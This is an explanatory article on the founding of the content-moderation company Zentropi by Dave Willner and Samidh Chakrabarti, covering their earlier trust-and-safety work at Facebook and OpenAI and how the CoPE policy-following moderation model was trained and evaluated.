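# Zentropi: how Dave Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti founded it, and its first two years

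## The founders' work on content rules before Zentropi

Zentropi is a San Francisco company that makes AI models for content moderation, which means finding and acting on content that breaks an online platform's rules. A customer supplies a content policy, a document that defines which content falls under a rule, and Zentropi's CoPE family of models labels text according to that policy. Dave Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti founded the company in 2024 after long careers at much larger companies. Willner had written rules for Facebook and Airbnb and run trust and safety at OpenAI, and Chakrabarti had led Facebook's elections team.

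### How a platform enforces a written rule

On a large platform, this work belongs to trust and safety, the company function that writes and enforces rules against abuse and harm. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018), a legal study of how platforms govern speech, called their methods "largely opaque", and much of what the public knows comes from leaks and former staff. The research institute Data & Society, commenting on internal Facebook manuals that had reached the press, described a simple division of labour in which users post and some flag what they object to, a small team inside the company sets the rules, and contract workers apply them. Facebook then had more than 3,000 of these contract workers.

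Applying a rule to a post means labeling it, or deciding whether it meets the policy's criteria. Reviewers cannot read everything on a platform with billions of posts, so companies also use classifiers, machine-learning models that assign labels to content. Engineers train a classifier on a large set of posts that reviewers have already labeled, until its output matches the reviewers' decisions closely enough. The classifier can then label new posts far faster than a human team could. A conventional classifier is trained only on these examples and not on the policy itself, so it reproduces mistakes and disagreements in the reviewers' labels.

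This arrangement makes rules laborious to change. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, give a sample hate speech policy that protects people on grounds such as religion, caste, disability and gender identity, but not profession, hobby or political party. Under that policy, a post planning violence against members of a religion counts as hate speech, while a post planning the same violence against journalists does not, though it may break a separate rule on threats. If the platform then decides to protect journalists too, policy staff can make the change in one sentence, but the existing labels become wrong for a whole class of posts, and the classifier will keep reproducing them. Reviewers have to learn the new rule and relabel the old examples or find new ones, then engineers have to retrain the model and check it.

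A large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, offers a way around this because it can take both the policy and the post as input. If the policy changes, the next label can change with it. Zentropi markets its models by contrasting this flexibility with classifiers that hold customers to "a fixed taxonomy". Willner and Chakrabarti did not have the option of using LLMs this way for most of their careers.

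### Willner at Facebook, Airbnb and OpenAI

Willner joined Facebook in 2008 to help users reset their passwords and then moved to the company's original team of moderators, according to *Dave Willner*, a Stanford University biography from his later fellowship there. Andrew Marantz's 2020 New Yorker article *Why Facebook Can't Fix Itself* reports that Willner was one of twelve moderators and that their rules fit on a single page. The guidelines were "just a bunch of examples". Moderators can use examples to decide similar cases, but for a new kind of post they have to guess the reason behind the examples, and two moderators may guess differently.

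Willner's next task was to replace the list. He wrote what the Stanford biography calls Facebook's first systematic content policies, and built the team that has maintained them since. He left in 2013 and advised several start-ups before Airbnb, the home-rental company, hired him in 2015 to build its community policy team. There he also took charge of quality and training for the company's trust team, which made him responsible for how people applied the rules as well as for their wording.

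Willner left Airbnb in 2021 and began working with OpenAI, first as a consultant. He became its first head of trust and safety in February 2022, according to NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down* (2023). OpenAI has described the team's job as building "the processes and capabilities to prevent misuse and abuse of AI technologies". OpenAI released ChatGPT during his tenure, and he took a prominent part in the debates over regulation and responsibility that followed, according to The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI’s trust and safety head steps down*.

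On Thursday 20 July 2023, Willner announced on LinkedIn that he was leaving the post because he could not combine such an intense job with raising young children. Some reports, including NDTV's, dated the announcement to the Friday. OpenAI kept him on as an adviser until the end of the year, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, temporarily took over the team. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role* noted that his farewell note did not mention the investigation, but offered no evidence that it was connected to his departure. Willner also wrote in the note that he wanted to help "smaller companies and early-stage professionals", a motive that was quoted less often.

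### Chakrabarti and Civic Integrity

Chakrabarti worked on elections before he worked on content rules. He studied planetary robotics at the MIT AI Lab, then went to Oxford and Cambridge as a Marshall Scholar and wrote dissertations in the history of science and in technology policy, according to Stanford University's *Samidh Chakrabarti*. At Google he led civic engagement products and was responsible for politics and elections features worldwide, according to mySociety's conference biography, *Samidh Chakrabarti*. He also worked at X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, and then spent six years at Facebook, where he founded and led the civic product group.

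His early projects there were about participation. Chakrabarti (2018), writing on Facebook's corporate site, estimated that the company's registration drive led more than two million people to register for the 2016 US election. He also wrote that Voting Plan, a tool that let users preview their local ballot and discuss it with friends, raised their knowledge of the ballot by a little over 6% on average. Both figures come from Facebook itself.

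The 2016 election changed the group's priorities. Russian actors had produced some 80,000 posts that reached about 126 million people in the United States over two years, and Facebook had not known. Chakrabarti conceded that the company had been "far too slow" to see how others were abusing the platform. Frances Haugen, a product manager, joined Facebook in 2019 and later leaked a large body of its internal research. In a conversation transcribed by Hendrix (2022), in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect One Year*, she said Facebook formed Civic Integrity after the election, "or they really start building it out". Her second description fits Chakrabarti's history better, since a civic group already existed in 2016.

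Much of the response Chakrabarti described in a 2018 post concerned who was speaking and how far posts spread. Facebook began letting users see every ad a page was running. It planned to make election advertisers confirm their identities and to keep a searchable archive of electoral ads. When outside fact-checkers labeled a story false, Facebook could cut its future views by 80%. These were company-wide measures, and in the post Chakrabarti did not distinguish his team's work from that of other teams.

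The technology site The Register (2018) granted that Chakrabarti had named the problems honestly, but complained that he then explained why Facebook would not adopt the remedies its critics wanted. On false news, for example, he had written that the company did not want to be "the arbiters of truth" and that the best deterrent was a discerning public. The criticism is fair on false news and echo chambers, but less so on foreign interference, where his post committed Facebook to checks that outsiders could verify.

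Chakrabarti defended Facebook's practice of leaving up hateful posts by government officials as newsworthy, though the company accepted that "reasonable people may disagree". Willner, his future co-founder, later criticized such exceptions. He told The New Yorker in 2020 that most of the document he had written was still in use, with surprisingly few changes, but that the company had added "big carve-outs that are just absolute nonsense". He argued that if hate speech is dangerous, it is more dangerous coming from somebody with power or an army. Chakrabarti was explaining his employer's policy, while Willner had been gone for seven years. Still, their disagreement shows how an exception can make a rule inconsistent even when reviewers are otherwise applying it correctly.

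Fortune (2021), describing Haugen's recruitment in 2019, put the Civic Integrity team at 200 people. Most reports of the team's end say 300, so it may have grown in between. By the 2020 election, its remit had widened to what Tech Policy Press' *Samidh Chakrabarti* calls "societal-level harms", which included humanitarian crises as well as elections. Before the vote, Facebook introduced temporary safeguards against misinformation and other abuse, including changes to how it ranked posts. It had removed many of them by mid-December, according to internal documents reported by another Fortune (2021) article, but some, such as an election war room, stayed until after the inauguration.

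### The break-up of the team

In early December 2020, a month after the election, Facebook split the team up. The Information, which had seen internal memos, reported that about 300 people would move into a bigger organization called Central Integrity, under vice president Guy Rosen. Chakrabarti was on leave, and the outlet expected him to look for a new role when he returned.

Facebook has always rejected the word "disbanded". It told VICE News that it had "integrated their work into a more cohesive, larger organization" to expand what the team did. Both sides agree that the staff kept working on integrity in other teams, but they disagree over whether a separate unit with its own leader had been worth keeping. TIME's *Inside Frances Haugen’s Decision to Take on Facebook* reported that Chakrabarti had asked his staff to take an oath to put the public good before Facebook's private interest.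 Reassigning the staff could not carry that commitment over to other teams. Haugen argued that a large company changes only if its leaders pick a group to go first and protect it. She took the break-up as a sign that Facebook's leaders had stopped doing so, and contacted a Wall Street Journal reporter the same day.

Others saw the decision as a rebuke. Former employees said management had tired of the team's criticisms, according to an account carried by Nieman Lab. US senators raised the break-up in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, archived by Vote Smart, and objected to Facebook's retreat from its election safeguards. *Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal Facebook memo, documents an older grievance that the communications and public policy teams often blocked changes that "could harm powerful political actors". Facebook's spokespeople told the press that such interventions were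 part of balancing free speech with safety. None of this proves why Facebook broke up the team in December 2020, but the memo makes it harder to dismiss the former employees' account as resentment.

Haugen also linked the break-up to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but the evidence for that is weaker. Facebook had banned the original Stop the Steal group, which spread the false claim that the election had been stolen, yet dozens of look-alike groups kept growing at a pace that an internal review called "meteoric". According to Fortune, the review found that Facebook had missed the wider harm by focusing on single violations. A more independent Civic Integrity team might have caught the pattern sooner, but more accurate labels on individual posts would not have fixed the problem.

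It is unclear when or why Chakrabarti left Facebook. His public biographies give no details and move straight on to Groq, a maker of AI chips, where he became chief product officer. Warzel already refers to him as a former Facebook team leader in *The Algorithm Tweaks Won't Save Us*, a newsletter about the Journal's 2021 reporting. The company was called Facebook throughout Willner's time there and for most or all of Chakrabarti's, and became Meta on 28 October 2021. Chakrabarti continued to criticise its election work after he left. In August 2022 he noted that Meta's plans for the US midterms did not mention temporary ranking changes, and called this "a big step backwards from 2020" (quoted in Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding*).

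### What the founders had seen fail

The rules Willner had written for Facebook survived, but he complained that exceptions for the powerful had made the policy as a whole look "transparently craven and incoherent". Better labeling will not fix this, because the failure lies in the policy and the people who amend it.

In 2018, Chakrabarti called policing political threats at a global scale "an open research problem" because machines struggled with the cultural nuances of intimidation. A phrase that is harmless in one country may be a threat in another, and a classifier trained on examples from the first will let it through. Facebook was hiring more than 10,000 people that year to work on safety and security, but he expected the problem to persist despite the hiring.

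By January 2024, when both were fellows at Stanford, Willner and Chakrabarti had written that large teams of human labelers are complicated to set up, take a great deal of work to train, and are "slow to redirect in the face of new rules". They also cited the toll on moderators' mental health. Machine learning had helped, but moderation remained labor-intensive. They proposed giving the written policy to an LLM, which in theory would be quicker to redirect and would stay consistent as the volume of content grew.

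## From Stanford research to a company, 2023 to 2024

Willner had tried this idea before he reached Stanford. OpenAI's staff got access to GPT-4, then unreleased, in about August 2022, and one of his first tests was whether it could moderate content. By his account in *Transcript* (Iyer, 2024), within a week or two he and a couple of engineers had the model reading a written policy and matching his decisions more than 90% of the time. He didn't say how many posts they tried, and they compared the model's decisions only with his own.

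Willner and Chakrabarti both held non-resident fellowships in the Program on the Governance of Emerging Technologies at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. Willner said they "ended up doing the same fellowship sort of coincidentally", with very similar ideas. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) calls them former Facebook colleagues, but they do not seem to have overlapped there. Willner left in 2013, and he said Chakrabarti ran Civic Integrity from 2015 to 2021, which would put Chakrabarti's exit in the year after the team's break-up.

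They wanted to know whether an LLM could label content by reading the policy itself, reliably and cheaply enough for a platform to use. They worked on better ways to write policies for existing models and on training smaller models for the task.

### Writing a policy for a model to read

In their January 2024 article, Willner and Chakrabarti gave six tips for labeling with existing models and warned that this approach could be "quite brittle". The models had no intuitive grasp of human norms and lost track of long instructions, so the policy had to make up for both weaknesses.

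1. Format the policy in Markdown, a simple way of marking headings, lists and bold type in plain text. Models have seen a lot of it in training. Bold each key term at its definition and at every later use.
2. Arrange the categories like a series of sieves, because a post that fits one category will not pass through to the next. The most common category generally goes first, which often means starting with what the platform allows. Move a category up if mistakes there would be costly, and put a narrow category before the broad one that contains it, such as child sexual abuse material before sexual content.
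3. Tell the model to reason step by step, and explain how each new section relates to the earlier ones.
4. Define the important concepts separately and build the rules out of them. Without a list of protected groups, a model may overlook gender or start protecting hobbyists.
5. Use small categories. When one long section on "prohibited speech" produces wrong labels, it is hard to tell which part of it confused the model.
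6. For each category, give examples of what it excludes as well as what it includes. Exclusions usually go first, since most posts will not match.

Their sample hate speech policy puts the tips to work with four labels.

| Label | Name | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| HS0 | Non-hateful text | No mention of a protected group, or only neutral or positive mentions |
| HS1 | Hate crime text (most severe) | Planning or organizing illegal acts against a protected group or its members |
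| HS2 | Dehumanizing hate text | Celebrating or wishing harm to a protected group, or implying that its members are less than human |
| HS3 | Contextualized hate text (least severe) | Hateful language inside a passage that describes a situation and is not itself hateful |

The model checks HS0 first. If the post fits, the model applies that label and stops. Otherwise, it chooses the most severe label that applies.

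Suppose a post calls on people to smash the windows of a political party's office. The policy does not protect political parties, so the model should choose HS0 and stop. If the policy had put HS1 first, the result might be different. The full definition of HS1 covers planning acts that "would be illegal if they happened to" a protected person, and smashing windows is illegal whoever owns them, so a very literal reader could choose HS1. To guard against this, the policy explicitly excludes planning to damage the property of a non-protected group from HS1.

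A harder case is a post that reads, "A man on the bus told me people of my religion are vermin, and nobody said a word." The writer is reporting abuse, which HS3 covers. But the quoted remark implies that a religious group is less than human, so HS2 arguably applies too, and the model has to pick the more severe label. The victim's complaint could then get the same label as the abuse. The policy writer could fix this by excluding from HS2 text that quotes dehumanizing language to report it. Putting HS3 before HS2 and having the model stop at the first match would also work. The published sample spells out exclusions only for HS1, so it doesn't settle this case.

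Willner and Chakrabarti admitted that such documents take a lot of work to maintain and are so repetitive that people may struggle to read them. Their own sample illustrates the problem, because the last entry in the list of what HS1 includes is actually an exclusion. They based the tips on their own experiments and experience, and published no test results with them. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) later cited research in which small changes to a prompt's wording produced inconsistent labels. That finding supports the advice to write carefully, but it also suggests that careful writing will not make a general-purpose model dependable.

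General-purpose LLMs also cost too much per decision and were too slow to check a post before it appeared, and better wording could not fix either problem. According to the 2025 paper, a request to a large model often cost a few cents. Even at one cent, a platform making a billion decisions a day would spend $10 million a day. The paper also put the limit for real-time filtering at about a tenth of a second. Willner compared moderating with GPT-4 to driving a Ferrari to the grocery store, which works but is expensive, and most people don't have a Ferrari. He and Chakrabarti proposed a new kind of LLM, specialized in interpreting content policies, that would be fast, cheap and accurate. They invited others to join the research.

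### Willner's case against human moderation

In March 2024, Willner presented the argument at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. He said that "we're bad at content moderation because we're bad at content moderation", and thought people were wrong to explain bad moderation mainly by bad motives. They ask whether Mark Zuckerberg is indifferent, greedy or malicious, and assume that he could fix Facebook if he wanted to.

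Content rules are often easier to agree on than to apply. Few people object to breastfeeding photos, but a platform has to distinguish them from other nudity consistently and at enormous scale. A rule that allows Pulitzer-winning photographs works only if every moderator can recognize them.

He then explained why people do this badly. Most moderators cannot use more than five or six pages of rules while making a thousand decisions a day. They read the rules, form a rough idea of them and work from that until they get into trouble, so their decisions lag behind when a rule changes. The work is often boring as well as traumatic. A day later, they usually cannot say why they made a particular decision. Many soon leave, and even Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety workers stayed only about nine months on average.

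A policy writer also cannot rely on common sense. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules included a general ban on anything "sexually explicit". The moderators immediately began removing photos of people kissing and holding hands.

Willner's most striking example came from Facebook's own staff. Twelve full-time employees, who had been doing the work for a year, separately decided which images to report as child sexual abuse material. They agreed only about 40% of the time. Willner did not explain how he counted agreement, and the method makes a large difference. With a yes-or-no choice, the average agreement between pairs of twelve people cannot fall below about 45%, even if they split six against six every time. The 40% therefore probably refers to images on which all twelve agreed. If so, and if their errors were independent, each person could have been giving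 the usual answer about 93% of the time. That would still be a worrying error rate for such material, but the 93% is close to the agreement Willner reported between GPT-4 and his own decisions, so his two figures do not show that the model was more consistent than people.

Accuracy was only one of his reasons for favoring LLMs. A model can take in hundreds of pages of rules, does not get tired, and can give a reason for each decision, which the platform then stores. A model's explanation once persuaded him that he had misapplied his own policy. He also expected LLMs to improve policy writing. Writers had been guessing how moderators would react to their wording, which he called "basically astrology". With a model, they could try several versions and compare the labels immediately.

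He accepted that the models would make mistakes and have biases, but argued that engineers could at least study the biases of one fixed model, while a human workforce's biases changed every time the staff turned over. He also warned that governments could use the same tools for censorship and surveillance.

### The argument about cost

Willner and Chakrabarti had opened their January article by claiming that LLMs could "revolutionize the economics of content moderation". *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, a Just Security article based partly on the Harvard talk, treated this economic appeal as a reason for suspicion. It argued that platforms could have employed moderators directly, paid them more, and given them good health care and a career path. Platforms had avoided doing so for 15 years, it said, and now had a cheaper alternative.

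The article's best evidence was a comparison OpenAI had published in August 2023, in which GPT-4 did about as well as people with light training but worse than experienced, well-trained moderators. The Just Security article concluded that a platform seeking the best moderation should pay for skilled staff and keep them. It also said LLMs were unlikely to spare people from seeing the worst material. TIME had reported that workers in Kenya labeled tens of thousands of passages, some describing child abuse and torture, to help build OpenAI's safety filters.

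Willner (2024) had already addressed much of this when he took questions after his talk. He said platforms probably should invest more, especially in learning to automate the work well, but he did not think any amount spent on the older technology would have produced results people liked. He suspected models would eventually outperform even the best human moderators working in the best conditions. He was sure they would outperform people working in actual conditions, though he conceded that this was not a high standard. He also expected people to keep overseeing the models' decisions.

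Another concern in the article was that LLMs make things up. Willner addressed this by supplying the policy text with every decision, so that the model did not have to rely on memory. He said this helped a lot but did not completely solve the problem.

The twelve Facebook employees were full-time staff from universities such as Stanford and Harvard. They were much closer to the workforce that Just Security wanted than to outsourced contractors, and they still disagreed, so better jobs alone would not have solved the problem. But OpenAI's comparison suggests that experience and training do help, and Willner had no later test that showed otherwise. He also could not control what platforms did with the savings. In August 2025, according to Bernard, TikTok announced that it would lay off moderators in favor of AI systems.

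### The first model and the founding of Zentropi

Willner told the Harvard audience that startups and smaller companies would probably work out the new methods first, because large companies change slowly. He expected platforms to buy more of their moderation tools from outside vendors, as they do with cybersecurity. He preferred vendors that let customers write and run their own rules over those that promised to "make all the bad things go away". He and Chakrabarti started such a company later that year.

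The company grew out of the Stanford work. The 2025 paper on CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator) lists Willner and Chakrabarti under Zentropi and their four co-authors under Stanford. Chakrabarti and colleagues thanked the university for its support, and OpenAI and SafetyKit, a startup that was already selling LLM-based moderation, for in-kind help.

The best evidence for Zentropi's founding date is *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community*, published on 4 November 2026, in which the company announced that it "turns two years old this week". That puts its start in early November 2024. Zentropi did not explain whether the birthday marks its legal incorporation, the day the founders began work or a public launch.

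The date that Zentropi celebrates could even mark the release of its first model. In *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), published on 22 October, Zentropi wrote that it had released the original CoPE "almost two years ago", and linked to a LinkedIn article by Willner introducing it. Taken literally, that means CoPE came out after 22 October 2024, probably within weeks of the celebrated date. The two posts do not show whether the model or the company came first.

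## How the first CoPE model was built and tested

Willner and Chakrabarti had concluded that general-purpose LLMs were too slow and expensive for most moderation, so they trained a small one only to label content. The first version, CoPE-A-9B, has about 9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Chakrabarti and colleagues explained how they made it in a December 2025 paper, about a year after the model came out.

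### Opposite labels for the same post

If every label in a training set follows the same policy, a model can do well without using the policy text, by learning what violations usually look like. To prevent this, the team trained the model on the same post under policies that required opposite labels, a method they called contradictory example training.

In a January 2026 blog post, which webfan.website's *Blog.zentropi.ai* reproduces, Zentropi illustrated the method with reclaimed slurs. Suppose a lesbian writer jokingly calls herself by a slur for lesbians. Under a policy that bans the slur in every context, the correct label is 1, meaning that the post meets the policy's criteria. Under a policy that allows members of the group to use it about themselves, the correct label is 0. A model has to use the policy to get both labels right, because a model with a fixed idea of hate speech will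 give the same answer both times.

For this to work, the policies had to be unambiguous, though it didn't matter whether they were wise. Chakrabarti and colleagues gave the example of a rule against "offensive content about protected groups", which a model could apply using general associations about what people find offensive. Those associations would not be enough to apply a policy that defines violence in an unusual way and protects an unusual list of groups.

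The team therefore avoided anything a reader could not judge from the text, such as whether a claim was true or what its author intended. They also used only English text and yes-or-no labels.

In March 2026, Zentropi published a demonstration using a post that calls a coworker incompetent, useless and pathetic. CoPE-A-9B scored the post 1.000 under a policy against personal insults and 0.000 under a policy against threats of violence. This is an easy test, because two conventional classifiers, one for insults and one for threats, could have produced the same result. The slur example is harder because both policies cover the same subject and differ only in an exception.

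### Binocular labeling

The team used binocular labeling to find ambiguities in their policies without having people label every post. The method compares the labels that two wordings of the same policy produce.

1. The team wrote a policy by hand.
2. They asked Claude 3 Opus, an LLM made by Anthropic, to rewrite it, "changing the language as much as you can" but keeping the meaning. They then corrected any odd phrasing.
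3. They labeled a set of public posts under the reworded policy, then labeled the same posts again under the original. For this they used SafetyKit's moderation tool, which ran on GPT-4 and reasoned in several passes before choosing a label.
4. They set aside the posts that had received the same label twice and reviewed only the others, choosing whichever label was more faithful to the policy.
5. They revised the policy to remove the ambiguities they had found, with help from the explanations SafetyKit gave for its labels.
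6. They repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9, then made a final round of corrections by hand.

F1, a score from 0 to 1, here measures how closely two sets of labels agree on which posts to flag. If both wordings flag the same 90 posts, and each also flags 10 that the other does not, the F1 is 0.9.

The two wordings of a policy could give different results for the complaint about a man on a bus who called the writer's religious group vermin. If the original bans "implying that a group is less than human" and the reworded version bans "calling a group subhuman", the tool might flag the post under the first because it quotes the insult, but not under the second because the writer doesn't mean it. The disagreement would send the post to a human reviewer, who would then notice that the policy doesn't say how to treat quoted insults.

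The method saves a lot of work, but if GPT-4 makes the same mistake under both wordings, the labels match and nobody looks at the post. Chakrabarti and colleagues also said that a suitable policy was one on which people would agree with an F1 of at least 0.9, but the procedure measures how well GPT-4 agrees with itself. They reported no comparable test with people. Such a test would be useful because people can disagree, as the twelve Facebook employees in Willner's story did.

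Later research supports testing policies by rewording them. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a policy without changing its meaning caused LLMs to change some of their labels. The model most sensitive to rewording under one policy could be the least sensitive under another, so a policy that GPT-4 applies consistently may be unclear to a different model.

### From one policy to twenty-five

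The team started with a moderate policy for each of seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. They then wrote four variants of each, some more permissive and some stricter, by adding or removing prohibitions and exceptions. The variants also went through binocular labeling, but this time the team kept the reworded text, so the five policies in each area differed in vocabulary as well as strictness.

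For some areas, they made another three to five versions of each of the five policies, or roughly 15 to 25 per area. These versions kept the original wording except for a small change that the model had to detect, such as the removal of one group from the list of protected groups.

The finished training set had about 60,000 labels, according to *CoPE-A* (Zentropi, 2024), the model's documentation page. If the team spread them evenly over seven areas with 5 to 25 policies each, and labeled every post under every policy for its area, each area had only about 340 to 1,700 different posts. Some of those posts would have taught the model little about reading policies because their label was the same under every policy. A death threat, for example, probably breaks all the violence policies, and a cake recipe breaks none. Chakrabarti and colleagues did not report how many posts had labels that differed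 between policies.

### A model that answers 0 or 1

The team trained CoPE-A-9B by fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B, a small LLM from Google whose parameters anyone can download. They used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The model takes a policy and a post and produces one token (a language model's basic unit of text), which is 1 if the post meets the policy's criteria and 0 if it doesn't.

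The recommended policy format keeps some of the founders' January 2024 advice, including separate definitions and lists of what each label includes and excludes. But CoPE-A-9B does no step-by-step reasoning and cannot choose among several categories. It also does not explain its answers, though Willner had named stored explanations as one advantage of using LLMs. Chakrabarti and colleagues listed explanations as future work.

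CoPE-A-9B is fast because it produces a single token. The team reported a response time of under 200 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100, so the model may not have met their own limit of 100 milliseconds for real-time filtering. Zentropi's January 2026 blog post gave the same speed but attributed it to "a single consumer GPU", whereas the A100 is a data center chip.

The policy and the post together must fit within 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counted about 3,000 words in the full content policy of Bluesky, a social network, and more than 26,000 in Meta's. Bluesky's would fit, but Meta would have to divide its policy by subject and run the model several times on each post. Dividing the policy might improve the labels, since *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well models apply custom policies,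 found that two of OpenAI's moderation models did much better when the relevant rules were picked out for them.

### The published scores

The team mainly compared CoPE with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose LLM from Meta, and two safety classifiers with fixed categories, Meta's LlamaGuard3-8B and Google's ShieldGemma-9B.

They reported three measures. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really do break the policy. Recall is the share of all violating posts that the model flags. F1 combines the two:

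F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This average, called a harmonic mean, stays low if either number is low. In the harassment test, GPT-4o had 100% precision but only 17% recall, so it would flag 17 of 100 harassing posts and no innocent ones. Its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.17 ÷ 1.17, or about 0.29, which the team reported as 30%. CoPE-A-9B would catch 78 of the 100 but also flag about 35 innocent posts, for an F1 of 0.73. A platform that suspended users automatically might prefer GPT-4o, because no innocent person would be suspended. CoPE-A-9B would be far more useful to a platform that sends flagged posts to human reviewers.

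| Test | CoPE-A-9B precision / recall | CoPE-A-9B F1 | GPT-4o precision / recall | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, team's own data | 89% / 93% | 91% | 97% / 78% | 87% |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 80% / 88% | 84% | 91% / 78% | 84% |
| Toxicity | 93% / 87% | 90% | 64% / 89% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% / 83% | 89% | 95% / 72% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% / 93% | 88% | 84% / 93% | 88% |
| Harassment | 69% / 78% | 73% | 100% / 17% | 30% |

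CoPE-A-9B had the higher F1 in four of the six tests and tied in the other two. Chakrabarti and colleagues described GPT-4o as a cautious labeler with precision between 91% and 100%, but their tables show precision of 64% for toxicity and 84% for self-harm. They were unsure why CoPE-A-9B did worst on harassment and suggested that the data might be inconsistent or the subject harder.

The same figures appear on *CoPE-A*, which Zentropi last updated on 19 December 2024, so the paper's claim to match "frontier models" (the most capable ones available) is based on a comparison from 2024. OpenAI had released newer models by the time the paper came out.

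### Who made the answer key

Except in the Ethos test, the correct answers came from the team's own labeling process. SafetyKit's GPT-4-based tool produced most of the labels, and people corrected some of them. CoPE-A-9B was trained on labels made the same way, so a high score partly reflects how well it learned to imitate the tool. The team kept the test posts and test policies out of the training data, which rules out simple memorization but does not make the labels independent.

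They used their own data because most public test sets do not include the instructions that the human labelers followed. A model can lose points on such a test for applying the policy it was given if the labelers had a different one in mind.

On Ethos, a public hate speech dataset labeled outside the project, CoPE-A-9B matched the much larger GPT-4o at 84%, and the two fixed-category classifiers scored 83% and 82%. On the team's own hate speech data, those classifiers scored 74% and 80%, against 91% for CoPE-A-9B. The wider gap could be because the team's policies departed from the usual definition of hate speech, since a fixed classifier cannot follow them. It could also be because the team's labels favored a model trained on labels from the same process. One outside test is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

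The test policies also closely resembled the training policies. The team held back a random selection of variants, some of which may have differed from a training policy by a single definition. Testing on these variants is a fair way to measure whether the model detects small changes. But customers would give the model policies on new subjects by writers with different styles, and the test provides little evidence of how well it would handle those.

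Zentropi defines toxicity narrowly, as hostility toward other people in the conversation, and warned in November 2025 that its toxicity labeler would therefore score differently on other datasets. GPT-4o flagged many posts that did not fit this definition, perhaps because it was using a more common one. CoPE-A-9B had trained on the founders' own toxicity policies, so its 15-point lead may reflect familiarity with them as well as skill at reading policies. The comparison tables do not include Gemma 2 9B before fine-tuning, or a version trained without contradictory examples. Either would have shown more directly how much the new method helped.

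### The missing areas and the retest

Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote that they evaluated the model in seven harm areas, but their tables cover only five, omitting violent threats and drug sales. They also mentioned an outside toxicity dataset but gave results only for their own.

In May 2026, Zentropi retested CoPE-A-9B on a test set with revised labels. The model had an F1 of 0.76 for violence and 0.68 for drugs, its lowest score in any area, according to *CoPE-B-A4B*, the documentation page for a later model. Its score for hate speech was 0.81, ten points below the original, and its score for toxicity fell from 0.90 to 0.77. Its scores for sexual content and self-harm rose to 0.95 and 0.91. The differences suggest that the scores depend heavily on who decides the correct answers, and how.

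The retest also included newer competitors. CoPE-A-9B, a small model from 2024, averaged 0.80 across the seven areas, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.78. GPT-5.4 did better on hate speech, scoring 0.91 to CoPE-A-9B's 0.81.

Small leads, such as the one in the average scores, may not mean much because the test appears to have been small. Zentropi did not publish the number of posts, but every recall figure for violence matches a fraction with a denominator of 39. ShieldGemma-9B's recall of 0.051, for example, is 2 out of 39. If there were only 39 violating posts, CoPE-A-9B caught 31 of them, and its true recall could plausibly be between about 64% and 89%.

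### Size, language and fairness

The team says CoPE-A-9B is about 1% of the size of frontier models, which would mean those models have around 900 billion parameters. The percentage is an estimate, because OpenAI has never disclosed the size of GPT-4 or GPT-4o. CoPE-A-9B runs on a single graphics chip, which is easier for customers to check and matters more for its cost.

Chakrabarti and colleagues trained and tested the model only in English, which they called "a significant limitation". They also had not systematically audited whether it treated demographic groups differently. They thought contradictory training might reduce bias by keeping the model from learning one fixed set of cultural assumptions, but said this still needed testing. The December 2024 documentation described a comprehensive bias evaluation as "still ongoing", and Zentropi used the same words in May 2026.

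### Tests by outsiders

No independent test of CoPE-A-9B seems to have appeared by late 2026. ROOST, an organization that develops open-source safety tools, repeats Zentropi's scores in its guide *Zentropi CoPE*. *SafePyramid* tested five safety models that accept custom policies, and *AdaGuard* (2026) compared its own model with several others, but neither included CoPE.

However, outside researchers have tested the broader idea. Majumdar and colleagues labeled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and gave general-purpose models different amounts of Bluesky's policy. Detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. A version of Llama Guard did poorly even with the full policy, which supports Zentropi's argument that models trained on fixed categories are hard to redirect.

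Their results also show why a high F1 in a test may not carry over to a live platform. The best model scored 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, most of which were violations, but only 0.60 on random posts, 2.7% of which were violations. If half the posts in CoPE-A-9B's original hate speech test were violations, its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 11% of the innocent posts. At those rates, in 1,000 posts with 27 violations, it would catch 25 but also flag about 112 innocent posts, and its F1 would fall from 0.91 to about 0.3. The real drop might be smaller, because ordinary posts are probably easier to label than the innocent ones in the test, but a customer would need to test the model on its own traffic to find out.

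Chakrabarti and colleagues also noted that nobody had a well-defined way to measure how well a model follows a change in policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) has since proposed having a model label the same posts under two policies and counting how many labels change. A model could score well by changing the wrong labels, so researchers also have to check its accuracy under each policy.

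## Launching the service and paying for it

Zentropi opened its platform to the public on 19 August 2025, about nine months after the date it celebrates as its birthday. It had previewed the service at TrustCon, a trust and safety conference, and tested it with early users it called design partners. In its launch post, which webfan.website reproduces, the company promised a working labeler "in minutes, not months". On the platform, a labeler is a policy made ready for a CoPE model to apply.

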